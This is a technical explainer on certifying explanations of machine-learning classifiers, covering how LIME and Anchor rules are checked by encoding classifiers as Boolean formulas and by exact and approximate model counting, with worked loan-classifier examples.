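# Certifying explanations of machine-learning classifiers by counting over constrained input spaces

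## What does it mean for an explanation of a classifier to be correct?

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something, such as a loan applicant or a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Machine learning produces classifiers by adjusting many internal quantities until the outputs fit a set of training examples, and the result can be accurate but unreadable. A neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees is called an opaque classifier because nobody can see how it reaches its decisions by inspecting its structure, often even when nothing about it is secret. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, observe that one can sometimes read the code and check every coefficient and still not understand how the classifier made a prediction, because there are too many coefficients.

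One response to opaque classifiers is to use only classifiers simple enough to read, such as small decision trees. Another is to keep the opaque classifier and explain its decisions after training, an approach called post-hoc explanation. The best-known post-hoc tool is LIME, which more than 21,000 papers had cited by January 2025 (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025, *Which LIME should I trust?*).

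A post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler description of what the classifier does, and it may be wrong. Different tools often give conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Across four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods make different assumptions about what feature importance means.

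That seems a fair verdict on importance scores, but the narrower question of which inputs the explanation and the classifier give the same result on has a definite answer. Once someone fixes the set of allowed inputs, certifying an explanation means estimating the share of them on which the two results match, with a proven margin of error. This is difficult because the allowed inputs are usually far too numerous to list.

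### Rules and surrogates

Work on certification has concentrated on LIME and its successor Anchor, both by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin. Both tools are black-box: they submit inputs to the classifier and look only at the outputs. (A white-box method needs the classifier's internals.)

The tools first translate the input into features that a person can read, usually yes-or-no ones. A feature might be whether a word is present in a text, or whether a patch of similar pixels stays visible in an image. For tables, LIME by default cuts each numeric column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, then reduces the column to a single bit that is 1 if the value falls in the same bin as the input being explained and 0 otherwise. Logic-based methods keep more detail. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva,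 2019) uses the common one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own Boolean variable and requires exactly one of them to be true.

LIME came first. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented it as a way to fit a surrogate, meaning a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. Call that input x, and let f(z) be the probability that the classifier gives to the class of interest on an input z. LIME makes many perturbed copies of x by changing some of its features, queries the classifier on each copy, and gives each copy z a weight π(z) that shrinks with its distance from x. It then looks for the linear function g that minimises

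Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the Boolean version of z and the sum runs over the copies. A cap on the number of nonzero coefficients keeps g short, and those coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's opening illustration a classifier predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

LIME's definition of "near" is loose. In the default version for tabular data, a copy's weight depends only on how many features fall in a different bin from x. If k of d features do, the weight is exp(−k / (1.5d)). A copy that differs in every feature therefore still has weight e^(−2/3), about 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that shares every bin with x. LIME also samples each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the samples therefore don't reflect correlations in the training data, so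 LIME may fit its surrogate partly to combinations of values that no real case has.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the linear function with an if-then rule. A rule A is a set of conditions that x meets. It is an "anchor" for the classifier's decision on x if

Pr[ z gets the same class as x | z meets A ] ≥ τ

where the tool draws z from some distribution of perturbed inputs, D, and τ is a threshold that the user sets (0.95 in the paper). Anchor starts from the empty rule, which fits everything, and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most promising candidates at each step and spends its queries where their ranking is still in doubt. Among rules that clear the threshold it prefers the one that covers the most inputs. Some rule always clears it, since a rule that lists every feature of x fits nothing but x. Close to a decision boundary, the search can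 end almost there. For one man to whom the classifier gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the rule needed nine of his twelve features.

Short rules are easier to read but also easier to get wrong. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) includes an Anchor rule for the Iris data, a set of measurements of flowers from three species. The rule predicts versicolor if the sepal is at most 3.0 cm wide and the petal is longer than 1.5 cm. But many flowers from another of the species, virginica, also have narrow sepals and petals far longer than 1.5 cm, so an accurate classifier would often have to contradict the rule.

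### Precision and fidelity

The precision of a rule is the share of allowed inputs matching the rule that receive the predicted class. The fidelity of a surrogate is the share of all allowed inputs on which the surrogate and the classifier give the same class. The cut-off between the two classes is usually 0.5.

A made-up example shows how precision and fidelity differ. Suppose a loan classifier looks at four yes-or-no features: high income, low debt, long credit history, and a job. It approves an applicant who has a high income and at least one of the other three. The rule "if income is high, approve" matches eight of the sixteen possible inputs and fails on one, the applicant with a high income and none of the other three features. Its precision is 7/8, or 87.5%. A surrogate that puts all its weight on income makes the same mistake, but its fidelity is 15/16, about 94%, because fidelity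 also counts the eight low-income inputs, which both the surrogate and the classifier refuse. So precision and fidelity figures are not comparable with each other, and a surrogate can score well because most inputs are easy to classify.

Fidelity is also an average, so a surrogate can have high fidelity and still disagree with the classifier on x, the input being explained. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* that LIME's surrogates systematically fail to reproduce the classifier's output on that input.

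Both definitions refer to all the allowed inputs, but an explainer can compute only an average over a sample of them. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) treat the true score, ρ, as a population mean and the score on the sample, ρ̂, as a sample mean. How far ρ̂ can be from ρ depends on the number of samples and on whether they are drawn uniformly from the allowed inputs.

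The loan rule shows both problems. It has one exception in eight, so a test on five random high-income applicants will miss the exception and give the rule a perfect score with probability (7/8)⁵, about 51%. Taking more samples fixes this, but it doesn't correct a skewed source. If the perturbation procedure never generates an applicant with a high income and nothing else, the score stays at 100% however many samples the tool draws.

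### Correct about the classifier

Here, an explanation is correct if it agrees with the classifier, even if the classifier is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighted image patches. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations were useful because they were faithful to a bad classifier. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, also distinguishes the predictive accuracy of a classifier from the descriptive accuracy of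 an explanation.

Whether people understand an explanation is a separate question. The US standards agency NIST (2021) lists "explanation accuracy" and "meaningful" as different principles for explainable AI. In a study with 26 students, Ribeiro and colleagues measured what they call human precision, which is how often people are right when they feel able to predict the classifier's behaviour on a new input. On census data about income, human precision was 100% after the students had seen one Anchor rule and 68% after one LIME explanation. On one image-question task, students with a LIME explanation did slightly worse than students with none (57.5% against 61.5%). The study is small, but it shows that an explanation can be locally accurate and still mislead its readers. A certificate of precision or fidelity covers only the relation between the explanation and the classifier.

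### How many exceptions are acceptable?

Under the strictest definition, a correct explanation is a set of feature values that forces the prediction on every allowed input. This is called an abductive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues take this view, and their running example is a small boosted-tree classifier for a data set of zoo animals. The classifier labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchor's explanation is that the animal has no hair, gives no milk, has no teeth and has no fins. A toad in the same data set meets all four conditions, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. Ignatiev and colleagues' own explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, and a tail. The classifier labels any input that meets all six a reptile.

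The toad is fatal to the rule only if one insists on zero exceptions. A rule with a 95% threshold has room for some toads. A more lenient standard therefore asks for the share of inputs on which the explanation holds, together with a proven bound on the error of that figure. Shrotri and colleagues state the requirement as

Pr[ (1 − ε)ρ ≤ ρ̂ ≤ (1 + ε)ρ ] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerance and δ the failure probability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a rule whose true precision is 0.80 gets an estimate between 0.72 and 0.88, except with probability at most 5%. An estimate of this kind, stated along with ε, δ and the set of allowed inputs, is what "certificate" means from here on.

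The main argument for allowing exceptions is that it permits shorter explanations. Koriche and colleagues imagine a loan approval for which a rule without exceptions needs six conditions, but a rule with only two of them, on income and on the ratio of debt to income, holds for 98% of the applicants it matches. They cite psychological research estimating that people can handle about four or five interacting conditions. However, the shorter rule is false for the other 2%, and the percentage doesn't identify who they are.

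The loosest standard counts an explanation as correct if it scores well on the samples the tool happened to generate. LIME follows this standard, since its original paper suggests estimating a surrogate's faithfulness on the same perturbed copies of the input that LIME used to fit it.

Anchor offers a statistical guarantee. It accepts a rule only when a lower confidence bound on the rule's precision exceeds τ, so the true precision is at least τ with probability 1 − δ. Yet Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, call Anchor's quality metrics purely heuristic. The two positions are compatible because the guarantee covers precision only under Anchor's own distribution D. For tables, Anchor samples from D by taking rows of a validation data set and fixing the values that the rule mentions. Precision over these samples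 can differ from precision over every combination of features that someone has declared possible, and in later tests it often did.

### Writing down the allowed inputs

Counting requires an exact statement of which inputs are allowed, usually written in propositional logic. A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT. An assignment gives each variable a value, and a satisfying assignment makes the whole formula true. If the variables are the Boolean features of an input, each assignment describes one input. The input constraint, written φ, is the formula whose satisfying assignments are exactly the allowed inputs. For a data set of bank clients, φ might require that a client's time since last contact be undefined exactly when the bank has never contacted the client.

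Most software takes the formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is a set of literals joined by OR. A CNF formula is a set of clauses joined by AND. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause.

If no applicant to the bank can have a high income without a job, the loan classifier's inputs must satisfy the constraint (NOT high income OR job), and 12 of the 16 do. The four excluded inputs include the applicant with a high income and nothing else, who was the only exception to the rule "if income is high, approve". The rule's precision therefore rises from 7/8 to 1 although neither the rule nor the classifier has changed, so a precision figure is incomplete without its constraint φ. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports this effect of constraints in experiments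 with real explainers, where background knowledge ruled out some of the counterexamples to their explanations.

A SAT solver is a program that takes a CNF formula and either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that there is none. If the classifier can be written as a formula, a solver can test the no-exceptions standard by searching for an input that satisfies φ and matches the rule but gets a different class. Any such input is a counterexample, like the toad, and a proof that none exists shows that the rule never fails. Finding the share of exceptions requires counting the satisfying assignments, not just finding one. This is called model counting, where "model" is the logicians' word for a satisfying assignment, not a trained model. A hundred Boolean features allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ satisfying assignments, about 10³⁰.

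## How does checking an explanation become a ratio of two counts?

Precision is the fraction of allowed inputs matching the rule that also get the predicted class. A model counter can compute it by counting the solutions to two formulas, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. In their assessment of Anchor, Narodytska and colleagues build both formulas from the same three parts.

- C(x, s) describes the classifier. Here x stands for the Boolean features of the input, and s is an extra variable that holds the class. The solutions with s = 1 must be exactly the inputs that the classifier puts in class 1, and the solutions with s = 0 exactly those it puts in class 0.
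- A(x) describes the rule. It is easy to write, because each condition in an Anchor rule concerns a single feature. Under the one-hot encoding, "sex is male" is one variable, and "education is dropout or high school" is two variables joined by OR.
- φ(x) is the input constraint.

Joining the three with AND leaves only the allowed inputs that match the rule, each labelled with its class. Write # for the number of satisfying assignments, ∧ for AND, and c for the predicted class. Then

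precision = #( C(x, s) ∧ A(x) ∧ φ(x) ∧ s = c ) / #( C(x, s) ∧ A(x) ∧ φ(x) )

This conditional count is the number of inputs under consideration that have some property, divided by the total number under consideration. The classifier's formula doesn't change the denominator because every input has exactly one class, so counting the solutions of A(x) ∧ φ(x) would give the same number.

Without an input constraint, the denominator is the product of the number of values each free feature can take, so computing it doesn't require a counter. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the same ratio and computes the denominator this way. Its example is a decision tree over three features with four, five and four possible values. An explanation that fixes only the third feature leaves 4 × 5 = 20 inputs. The tree gives 14 of them the predicted class, so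 the precision is 70%. Fixing the first feature too leaves five inputs, four of them in the predicted class, and the precision rises to 80%. When the constraint φ ties some features to others, multiplication gives the wrong answer, and both the numerator and the denominator require a counter.

### A loan classifier with four features

An example loan classifier has four inputs: whether the applicant is employed (x₁), owns a home (x₂), is a student (x₃) and has defaulted on an earlier loan (x₄). It approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: being employed, owning a home and having no earlier default. The rule to check is "employed implies approve".

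With s for approval, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT, six clauses describe the classifier:

(¬s ∨ x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬s ∨ x₁ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬s ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (s ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (s ∨ ¬x₁ ∨ x₄) ∧ (s ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₄)

The clauses with ¬s forbid approval when two of the good signs are missing, and the clauses with s force approval when two are present. The rule is the one-variable clause (x₁). If every combination of features is possible, φ is empty. A lender who knows that students cannot own homes adds the clause (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) to φ, and a lender who also knows that students cannot have defaulted adds (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄).

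Eight of the sixteen inputs match the rule:

| Home owner | Student | Prior default | Classifier | Allowed if students cannot own homes | Allowed if students also cannot have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | approve | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | refuse | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | approve | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | approve | yes | yes |
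| yes | no | yes | approve | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | approve | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | approve | no | no |

With no constraint, the precision is 6/8, or 75%. The exceptions are the two employed applicants who have defaulted and own no home. If students cannot own homes, the last two rows drop out. The classifier approves both, so the precision falls to 4/6, about 67%. Also ruling out student defaults removes one of the exceptions, and the precision rises to 4/5, or 80%. Adding knowledge about the inputs can therefore raise or lower the precision.

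### Fidelity has the same form

For a surrogate, the inputs under consideration are all the allowed ones, and the property to count is agreement:

fidelity = #( φ(x) ∧ surrogate and classifier give x the same class ) / #φ(x)

Counting the numerator with a formula requires a formula for the surrogate as well. A linear surrogate with a cut-off is a linear inequality over Boolean variables. Izza and colleagues note that standard tools convert such inequalities into CNF efficiently.

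Suppose the surrogate for the loan classifier is g = 0.2 + 0.6·x₁ with a cut-off of 0.5, so it approves exactly the employed applicants. It agrees with the classifier on six of the eight employed cases. It also agrees on six of the eight unemployed cases, because the classifier approves only the two unemployed home owners with no default. The fidelity is therefore 12/16, or 75%. If students cannot own homes, the fidelity is 9/12, still 75%, although the same constraint lowered the rule's precision. With both constraints, it is 8/10, or 80%.

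LIME reduces each numeric value to a single bit, so many different rows can share one Boolean version. Shrotri and colleagues follow LIME and pick one of the matching values at random. The classifier may give two such rows different outputs, in which case the numerator depends on which row the tool picks. The ratio has a single value for features that are Boolean or categorical from the start and that the surrogate receives in full.

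### Turning a neural network into clauses

A person can write clauses by hand for a classifier that fits in one sentence, but a trained neural network needs a mechanical procedure. The simplest case is a binarized neural network (BNN), in which the weights and the signals between layers are all −1 or +1. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2017) gives an exact encoding for BNNs, which the assessment of Anchor reuses.

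A neuron in such a network works in three steps. It multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds up the products and adds a bias b. A normalisation step then shifts and rescales the total, using four constants μ, σ, α and γ that training has fixed. Finally the neuron outputs +1 if the result is at least zero and −1 otherwise. So it outputs +1 exactly when

α · (Σ wⱼxⱼ + b − μ) / σ + γ ≥ 0

Encoding the steps one at a time would mean handling real numbers at each of them. It is better to merge them and move all the constants to the right. For positive α and σ the condition becomes

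Σ wⱼxⱼ ≥ μ − b − σγ/α

The left side is a sum of +1s and −1s, so it is an integer. Rounding the right side up to the next integer, T, therefore doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. (If α is negative, the inequality flips and the rounding goes down.) So the encoding is exact even though the constants are real numbers.

The next step replaces −1 and +1 with false and true. A product wⱼxⱼ is +1 when the input has the same sign as its weight. If t of the n products are +1, the sum is t − (n − t) = 2t − n, so the condition is t ≥ (n + T)/2, and we can again round the right side up to the next integer, D. The neuron is now a cardinality constraint, which requires at least D of n literals to be true. Each literal is the input itself if the weight is +1 and its negation if the weight is −1.

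*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) works through a neuron with three inputs, weights of +1, b = −2.0, μ = −0.37, σ = 1, α = 0.8 and γ = 2.0. The right side is −0.37 + 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.87, which rounds up to 0. With n = 3 and T = 0, D is 1.5 rounded up to 2, so the neuron fires when at least two of its three inputs are true. With x₁, x₂ and ¬x₄ as its inputs, this neuron is the loan classifier.

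What remains is to express "at least D of n" in clauses. The 2017 encoding uses a sequential counter, which keeps a running total in Boolean variables. Call the literals l₁ to lₙ, and let r(i, j) be a new variable that is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. Then

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i − 1, j) ∨ ( lᵢ ∧ r(i − 1, j − 1) )

because the first i literals include j true ones either if the first i − 1 already did, or if they included j − 1 and the next literal is true. The neuron's output is r(n, D). An employed applicant with no home and a past default has the literals true, false, false. The running total reaches 1 and stays there, r(3, 2) is false, and the classifier refuses. Each of these equivalences takes only a few clauses.

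The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the formula for the network is the AND of the formulas for its neurons. The last layer computes a score for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, the condition that class 0 scores at least as high as class 1 rearranges into another inequality with an integer on the left, and s records whether it holds. With more classes, the encoding compares every pair.

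The formulas are long even for networks with three internal blocks and about 25 neurons per layer. Narodytska and colleagues needed 21,000 variables and 80,000 clauses for loan data, and up to 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses for data on released prisoners. These small networks were as accurate on the three data sets as the boosted trees in the original Anchor experiments, so the restriction to −1 and +1 lowered accuracy little there. Baluta and colleagues replace the sequential counter with a sorting circuit and show that the length of their formula grows only linearly with the size of the network.

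Baluta and colleagues also translate in the other direction, turning any CNF formula into a binarized network. The network has one neuron for each clause, which fires if at least one of the clause's literals is true, and a final neuron that fires only if all the others do. Counting the inputs that a binarized network accepts is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of any CNF formula.

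### Encodings that spoil a count

The counter variables r(i, j) keep the formula short and are not features of the input. Rewriting a formula in CNF without new variables can make it exponentially longer. The standard method, the Tseitin transformation, avoids this by giving each part of the original formula its own variable.

A SAT solver can use a formula with new variables as long as it is equisatisfiable with the old one, meaning that it has a solution if and only if the old one does. Equisatisfiability is too weak for counting because the number of solutions can change. *Model Counting in Product Configuration* (2010) gives the example a ∨ (b ∧ c), which has five solutions. Suppose a new variable t replaces b ∧ c. If the clauses require only that t implies b ∧ c, the new formula has six solutions, because t can be either true or false when a, b and c are all true. If the clauses make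 t equivalent to b ∧ c, the new formula has five solutions.

Such errors do not cancel when one count is divided by another. Suppose someone encodes approval in the loan example with a new variable for each pair of good signs: t₁ for a job and a home, t₂ for a job and no default, and t₃ for a home and no default. The clauses make each variable imply its pair and require at least one of the three to be true. A SAT solver will get correct answers from this encoding, but an applicant with all three good signs can satisfy it in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways. Two employed applicants have all three good signs and four have exactly two, so the count of approvals is 2 × 7 + 4 = 18 instead of 6. The refusals need no new variables, so their count is still 2. The precision comes out as 18/20, or 90%, instead of the correct 75%.

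Baluta and colleagues give a condition that prevents this, which they call equi-witnessability. Let F be the original formula, over a set of variables X, and let G be its encoding, over X and some new variables Y. F is equi-witnessable to G if

(a) every solution of F extends to a solution of G for some choice of values for Y, and

(b) every solution of G becomes a solution of F when one deletes the values of Y.

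The condition does not limit how many ways a solution of F extends to G, so G may still have more solutions than F. The projected count corrects for this. It is the number of distinct assignments to X that remain after deleting Y from every solution of G. Baluta and colleagues' count-preservation lemma states that if F is equi-witnessable to G, the projected count of G on X equals the ordinary count of F. By (a), every solution of F is among the remaining assignments, and by (b), every remaining assignment is a solution of F, so the two sets are the same. In the loan example, projection onto x₁ to x₄ merges the seven copies of each applicant into one and restores the 75%.

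A second lemma lets one encode the classifier, the rule and φ separately and join the encodings at the end. If F₁ is equi-witnessable to G₁ and F₂ to G₂, then F₁ ∧ F₂ is equi-witnessable to G₁ ∧ G₂, provided that the two encodings share no new variables. If they shared a new variable, one encoding might require it to be true where the other requires it to be false, and the joint formula would lose a solution.

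Some encodings, such as the Tseitin transformation with equivalences, need no projection because each input extends to exactly one solution. *Faster #PPM from faster #3SAT* (2026) proves that a circuit with n inputs and g gates becomes a CNF formula with n + g variables, at most 4g + 1 clauses, and exactly as many solutions as the circuit has accepted inputs. The counts match because the inputs determine the value of every gate. The same holds for a binarized network with sequential counters, because the input fixes the counters in the first layer, these fix the layer's outputs, and so on up to s. Narodytska and colleagues therefore did not need projection to get correct counts. They still gave their approximate counter, ApproxMC, the list of input variables, because it runs much faster with that information.

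### Which classifiers and inputs fit into a formula?

Decision trees are easier to encode than networks. Each path from the root to a leaf is an AND of the tests along it, and the formula for a class is the OR of all the paths that end in that class. A random forest returns the class that most of its trees predict, so *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (2020) combines the trees' formulas with a majority gate, which is again a cardinality constraint.

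*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) encodes a numeric feature by collecting every threshold that a forest applies to it, cutting its range at those points, and giving each resulting interval a Boolean variable. The forest cannot distinguish two values in the same interval, so the intervals are enough to determine whether a rule ever fails. But a count treats each interval as one case, however wide it is. The paper's example forest has three trees and predicts heart disease from blocked arteries, good circulation, chest pain and weight, with a single threshold for weight at 75. For the rule "chest pain implies heart disease", the forest predicts disease in five of the eight matching cases, or 62.5%. If weight could be any whole number from 41 to 140, 65 of the 100 values would lie above the threshold, and the share would be about 66%. A precision figure for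 a forest with numeric features is therefore hard to interpret without the intervals or weights for them.

Izza and Marques-Silva's formulas for 100 trees are about the same size as those for small networks. One for a data set on appendicitis has 5,181 variables and 10,085 clauses, and one for a data set with 64 features and ten classes has 36,708 variables and 70,224 clauses. The two designed the encoding for a SAT solver, which can show that the predicted class loses by comparing it with any rival class that wins. An input on which several rivals win can therefore have several solutions, so a plain count could include it more than once. For counting, Izza and colleagues use an adapted version that compares the predicted class with every rival.

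Boosted trees add real-valued scores, whereas a forest counts votes, and ordinary neural networks pass real numbers from layer to layer, so the rounding argument for binarized networks does not apply to them. Earlier work on explaining both kinds of model used solvers that handle arithmetic as well as logic, and a counter for CNF formulas cannot use those encodings directly. Shrotri and colleagues consider the need for a formula a severe limit on the approach, and their own method only queries the classifier.

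The formula also has to encode the inputs. For tables this is mostly routine, but mistakes change the count. Baluta and colleagues store a race feature with five categories in three bits. Three bits have eight settings, so they add a constraint that rules out the three unused ones. Without it, the count would include inputs whose race is none of the five categories. One-hot encoding has more invalid settings to rule out, since five variables have 32 settings and only five are valid.

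Natural images are much harder to describe with a formula. A formula that allows every combination of pixels is easy to write, but nearly all of those combinations look like static. Nobody knows a short formula that picks out the ones that look like photographs. Narodytska and colleagues acknowledge that images may have no suitable formula and leave the problem open.

A formula can describe the neighbourhood of a particular image. Baluta and colleagues shrink pictures of handwritten digits to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels and count the changes that alter a network's answer. "Differs from this image in exactly five pixels" is a cardinality constraint, and about 75 million images satisfy it. On average over 30 starting images, a network with one layer of 100 neurons gave 22% of these altered images a different class from the original. This figure covers only noisy copies of particular digits,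 and a precision figure for handwritten digits in general would need a formula that describes which images are handwritten digits.

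## How can inputs be counted when there are too many to list?

A counter has to account for every satisfying assignment of a formula, while a SAT solver can stop at the first one it finds. Naik, Garg and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) that solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, far more than counters can manage.

Complexity theory explains the gap. A problem in NP asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a formula has a solution, and any proposed solution is quick to check. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the counting versions of these problems, which ask how many solutions there are. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (Meel, 2017) traces the main results. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of a Boolean formula is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem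 in #P. Seinosuke Toda later proved that a single call to such a counter would be enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes that begins with NP.

Counting can be hard even when solving is trivial. If a CNF formula contains no negations, setting every variable to true satisfies it. Yet counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable, according to Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*. So how quickly a solver finds one exception to a rule is a poor guide to how long it would take to count them all.

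These results concern the worst case, and many formulas that people actually want to count are easier.

### Exact counting and compilation

The simplest exact counter picks a variable, counts the solutions where it is true and those where it is false, and adds the two counts. If a partial assignment satisfies every clause and leaves k variables unassigned, the counter adds 2ᵏ without branching further.

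Modern counters add three techniques. They record the cause of each dead end as a new, "learned" clause. When clauses fall into groups that share no variables, they count each group separately and multiply the results. Counting two groups of 30 variables separately involves at most 2 × 2³⁰ cases, whereas counting them together could involve 2⁶⁰. Finally, they cache each group's count so they can reuse it if the same group appears again. These techniques can interfere with each other. *Model Counting*, the report of a research meeting in Japan (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026), summarises a talk in which Jean-Marie Lagniez described "cache poisoning", a fault that arises when learned clauses interact with the separate groups.

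The counter Ganak saves memory by storing short random fingerprints of the groups. If two different groups have the same fingerprint, the count may be wrong, so Sharma, Roy and colleagues call it a "probabilistic exact" counter. In a certificate, its count would have an ε of zero and a nonzero δ. In *Ganak*, they found that the counter's answer equalled the exact count on every benchmark they tested.

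Another way to count exactly is to compile the formula into a form that makes counting easy. One such form is the binary decision diagram, which tests one variable at each node and merges nodes that lead to the same results. The loan classifier approves anyone with at least two of three good signs: a job, a home and no earlier default. Its diagram needs four nodes:

- Node 1 tests for a job. If the applicant has one, go to node 2, otherwise to node 3.
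- Node 2 tests for a home. If the applicant owns one, approve, otherwise go to node 4.
- Node 3 also tests for a home. If the applicant owns one, go to node 4, otherwise refuse.
- Node 4 tests for an earlier default. If there is one, refuse, otherwise approve.

Counting works upwards from the bottom, giving each node the average of its two branches. Node 4 gets ½ because the classifier approves half of the inputs that could reach it. Node 2 gets (1 + ½)/2 = ¾, node 3 gets (½ + 0)/2 = ¼, and node 1 gets (¾ + ¼)/2 = ½, so the classifier approves 8 of the 16 inputs. The ¾ at node 2 is the precision of the rule "employed implies approve", which matches the 75% found by listing the inputs.

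A more general form is deterministic decomposable negation normal form (d-DNNF), a circuit of ANDs and ORs in which the parts of each AND share no variables and no two alternatives of an OR can both be true. The inputs that satisfy the circuit can be counted in a single pass by multiplying the counts at each AND and adding them at each OR. Before the addition, each alternative's count is doubled for every variable that it leaves out but another alternative of the same OR contains.

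Compilation is useful for checking explanations because the same compiled classifier can be used to check many rules. Each new rule requires fixing the features it mentions and repeating the counting pass. However, the compiled form can be exponentially larger than the formula. In 2019, Narodytska and colleagues judged exact counting infeasible in practice even for small classifiers and named an effective compiler from binarized networks to decision diagrams as the main challenge for future work.

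### Counting with random parity constraints

Theorists have known since the 1980s how to approximate a count with a solver and randomness. *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (Meel, Vardi and colleagues, 2015) reports that implementations of the early algorithms failed on formulas with a few tens of variables. Practical tools of the time scaled better but often gave no guarantee of accuracy, and their estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

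ApproxMC, the counter behind the assessment of Anchor, has both a guarantee and reasonable speed. Given a formula F, it returns an estimate c such that

Pr[ #F/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) · #F ] ≥ 1 − δ

At ε = 0.8, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count in either direction. If the user supplies a set S of variables, #F is the projected count on S.

The basic tool is the XOR constraint, which requires the number of true variables in a chosen subset to be odd or requires it to be even. ApproxMC generates one at random by including each variable in S with probability 1/2, then choosing odd or even with equal probability. Each constraint keeps about half of the solutions. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces this idea to Valiant's work on formulas with a single solution.

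A random constraint halves the set only on average. In the loan example, requiring an odd number of true values among x₁ (employed) and x₃ (student) keeps four of the eight approved inputs, exactly half. But if the coin flips select x₁ alone and again require an odd number, the constraint keeps all six approved inputs with an employed applicant. Doubling the number of remaining inputs gives 8 in the first case and 12 in the second.

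Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, set out the full procedure:

1. Compute a threshold from the tolerance: 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)².
2. List solutions one at a time, adding a clause after each to stop the solver from finding it again. If the solutions run out before the list reaches the threshold, return the exact count.
3. Otherwise, draw a series of random XOR constraints and find the smallest number m of them that leaves fewer solutions than the threshold. The solutions that satisfy the first m constraints make up one cell out of 2ᵐ.
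4. List the solutions in this cell and multiply their number by 2ᵐ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh constraints and return the median of the results.

At ε = 0.8, the threshold is about 72 (the software uses 73). Suppose the formula has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 solutions. Thirteen XOR constraints leave about 128 on average, which is above the threshold, and fourteen leave about 64. If the cell after fourteen constraints holds 61 solutions, this round's estimate is 61 × 2¹⁴ = 999,424, which is 4.7% too low. The solver has listed at most 73 solutions for each number of constraints it tried, instead of listing all of the roughly one million.

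Adding constraints can only remove solutions, so ApproxMC can find m by a kind of binary search. The number of solver calls grows with the logarithm of the number of variables in S. Greater accuracy requires more work. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic with Counting* (2026) runs ApproxMC at ε = 0.05, where the formula in step 1 gives a threshold of about 4,550. ApproxMC then has to list about 63 times as many solutions per cell.

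### Why is pairwise independence enough?

The estimate is good if the cell's size is close to its average. Each of the N solutions satisfies m random XOR constraints with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the average cell size is μ = N/2ᵐ. How far the cell's size is likely to be from μ depends on its variance, which is the sum of the variances for the individual solutions plus a covariance term for each pair of solutions. If any two solutions fall in the cell independently of each other, all the covariances are zero and the variance is less than μ.

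Any two solutions satisfy a random XOR constraint independently of each other. They differ in some variable, which is true in the first and false in the second. If the coin that decides whether the constraint includes this variable is flipped last, the outcome for the second solution is already settled, because a false variable doesn't change its parity. Including the variable does change the parity of the first solution, so the first still has an even chance of satisfying the constraint. Larger sets of solutions need not be independent. With two variables there are four assignments, and whether three of them satisfy an XOR constraint determines whether the fourth does. This doesn't affect the variance, which depends only on pairs.

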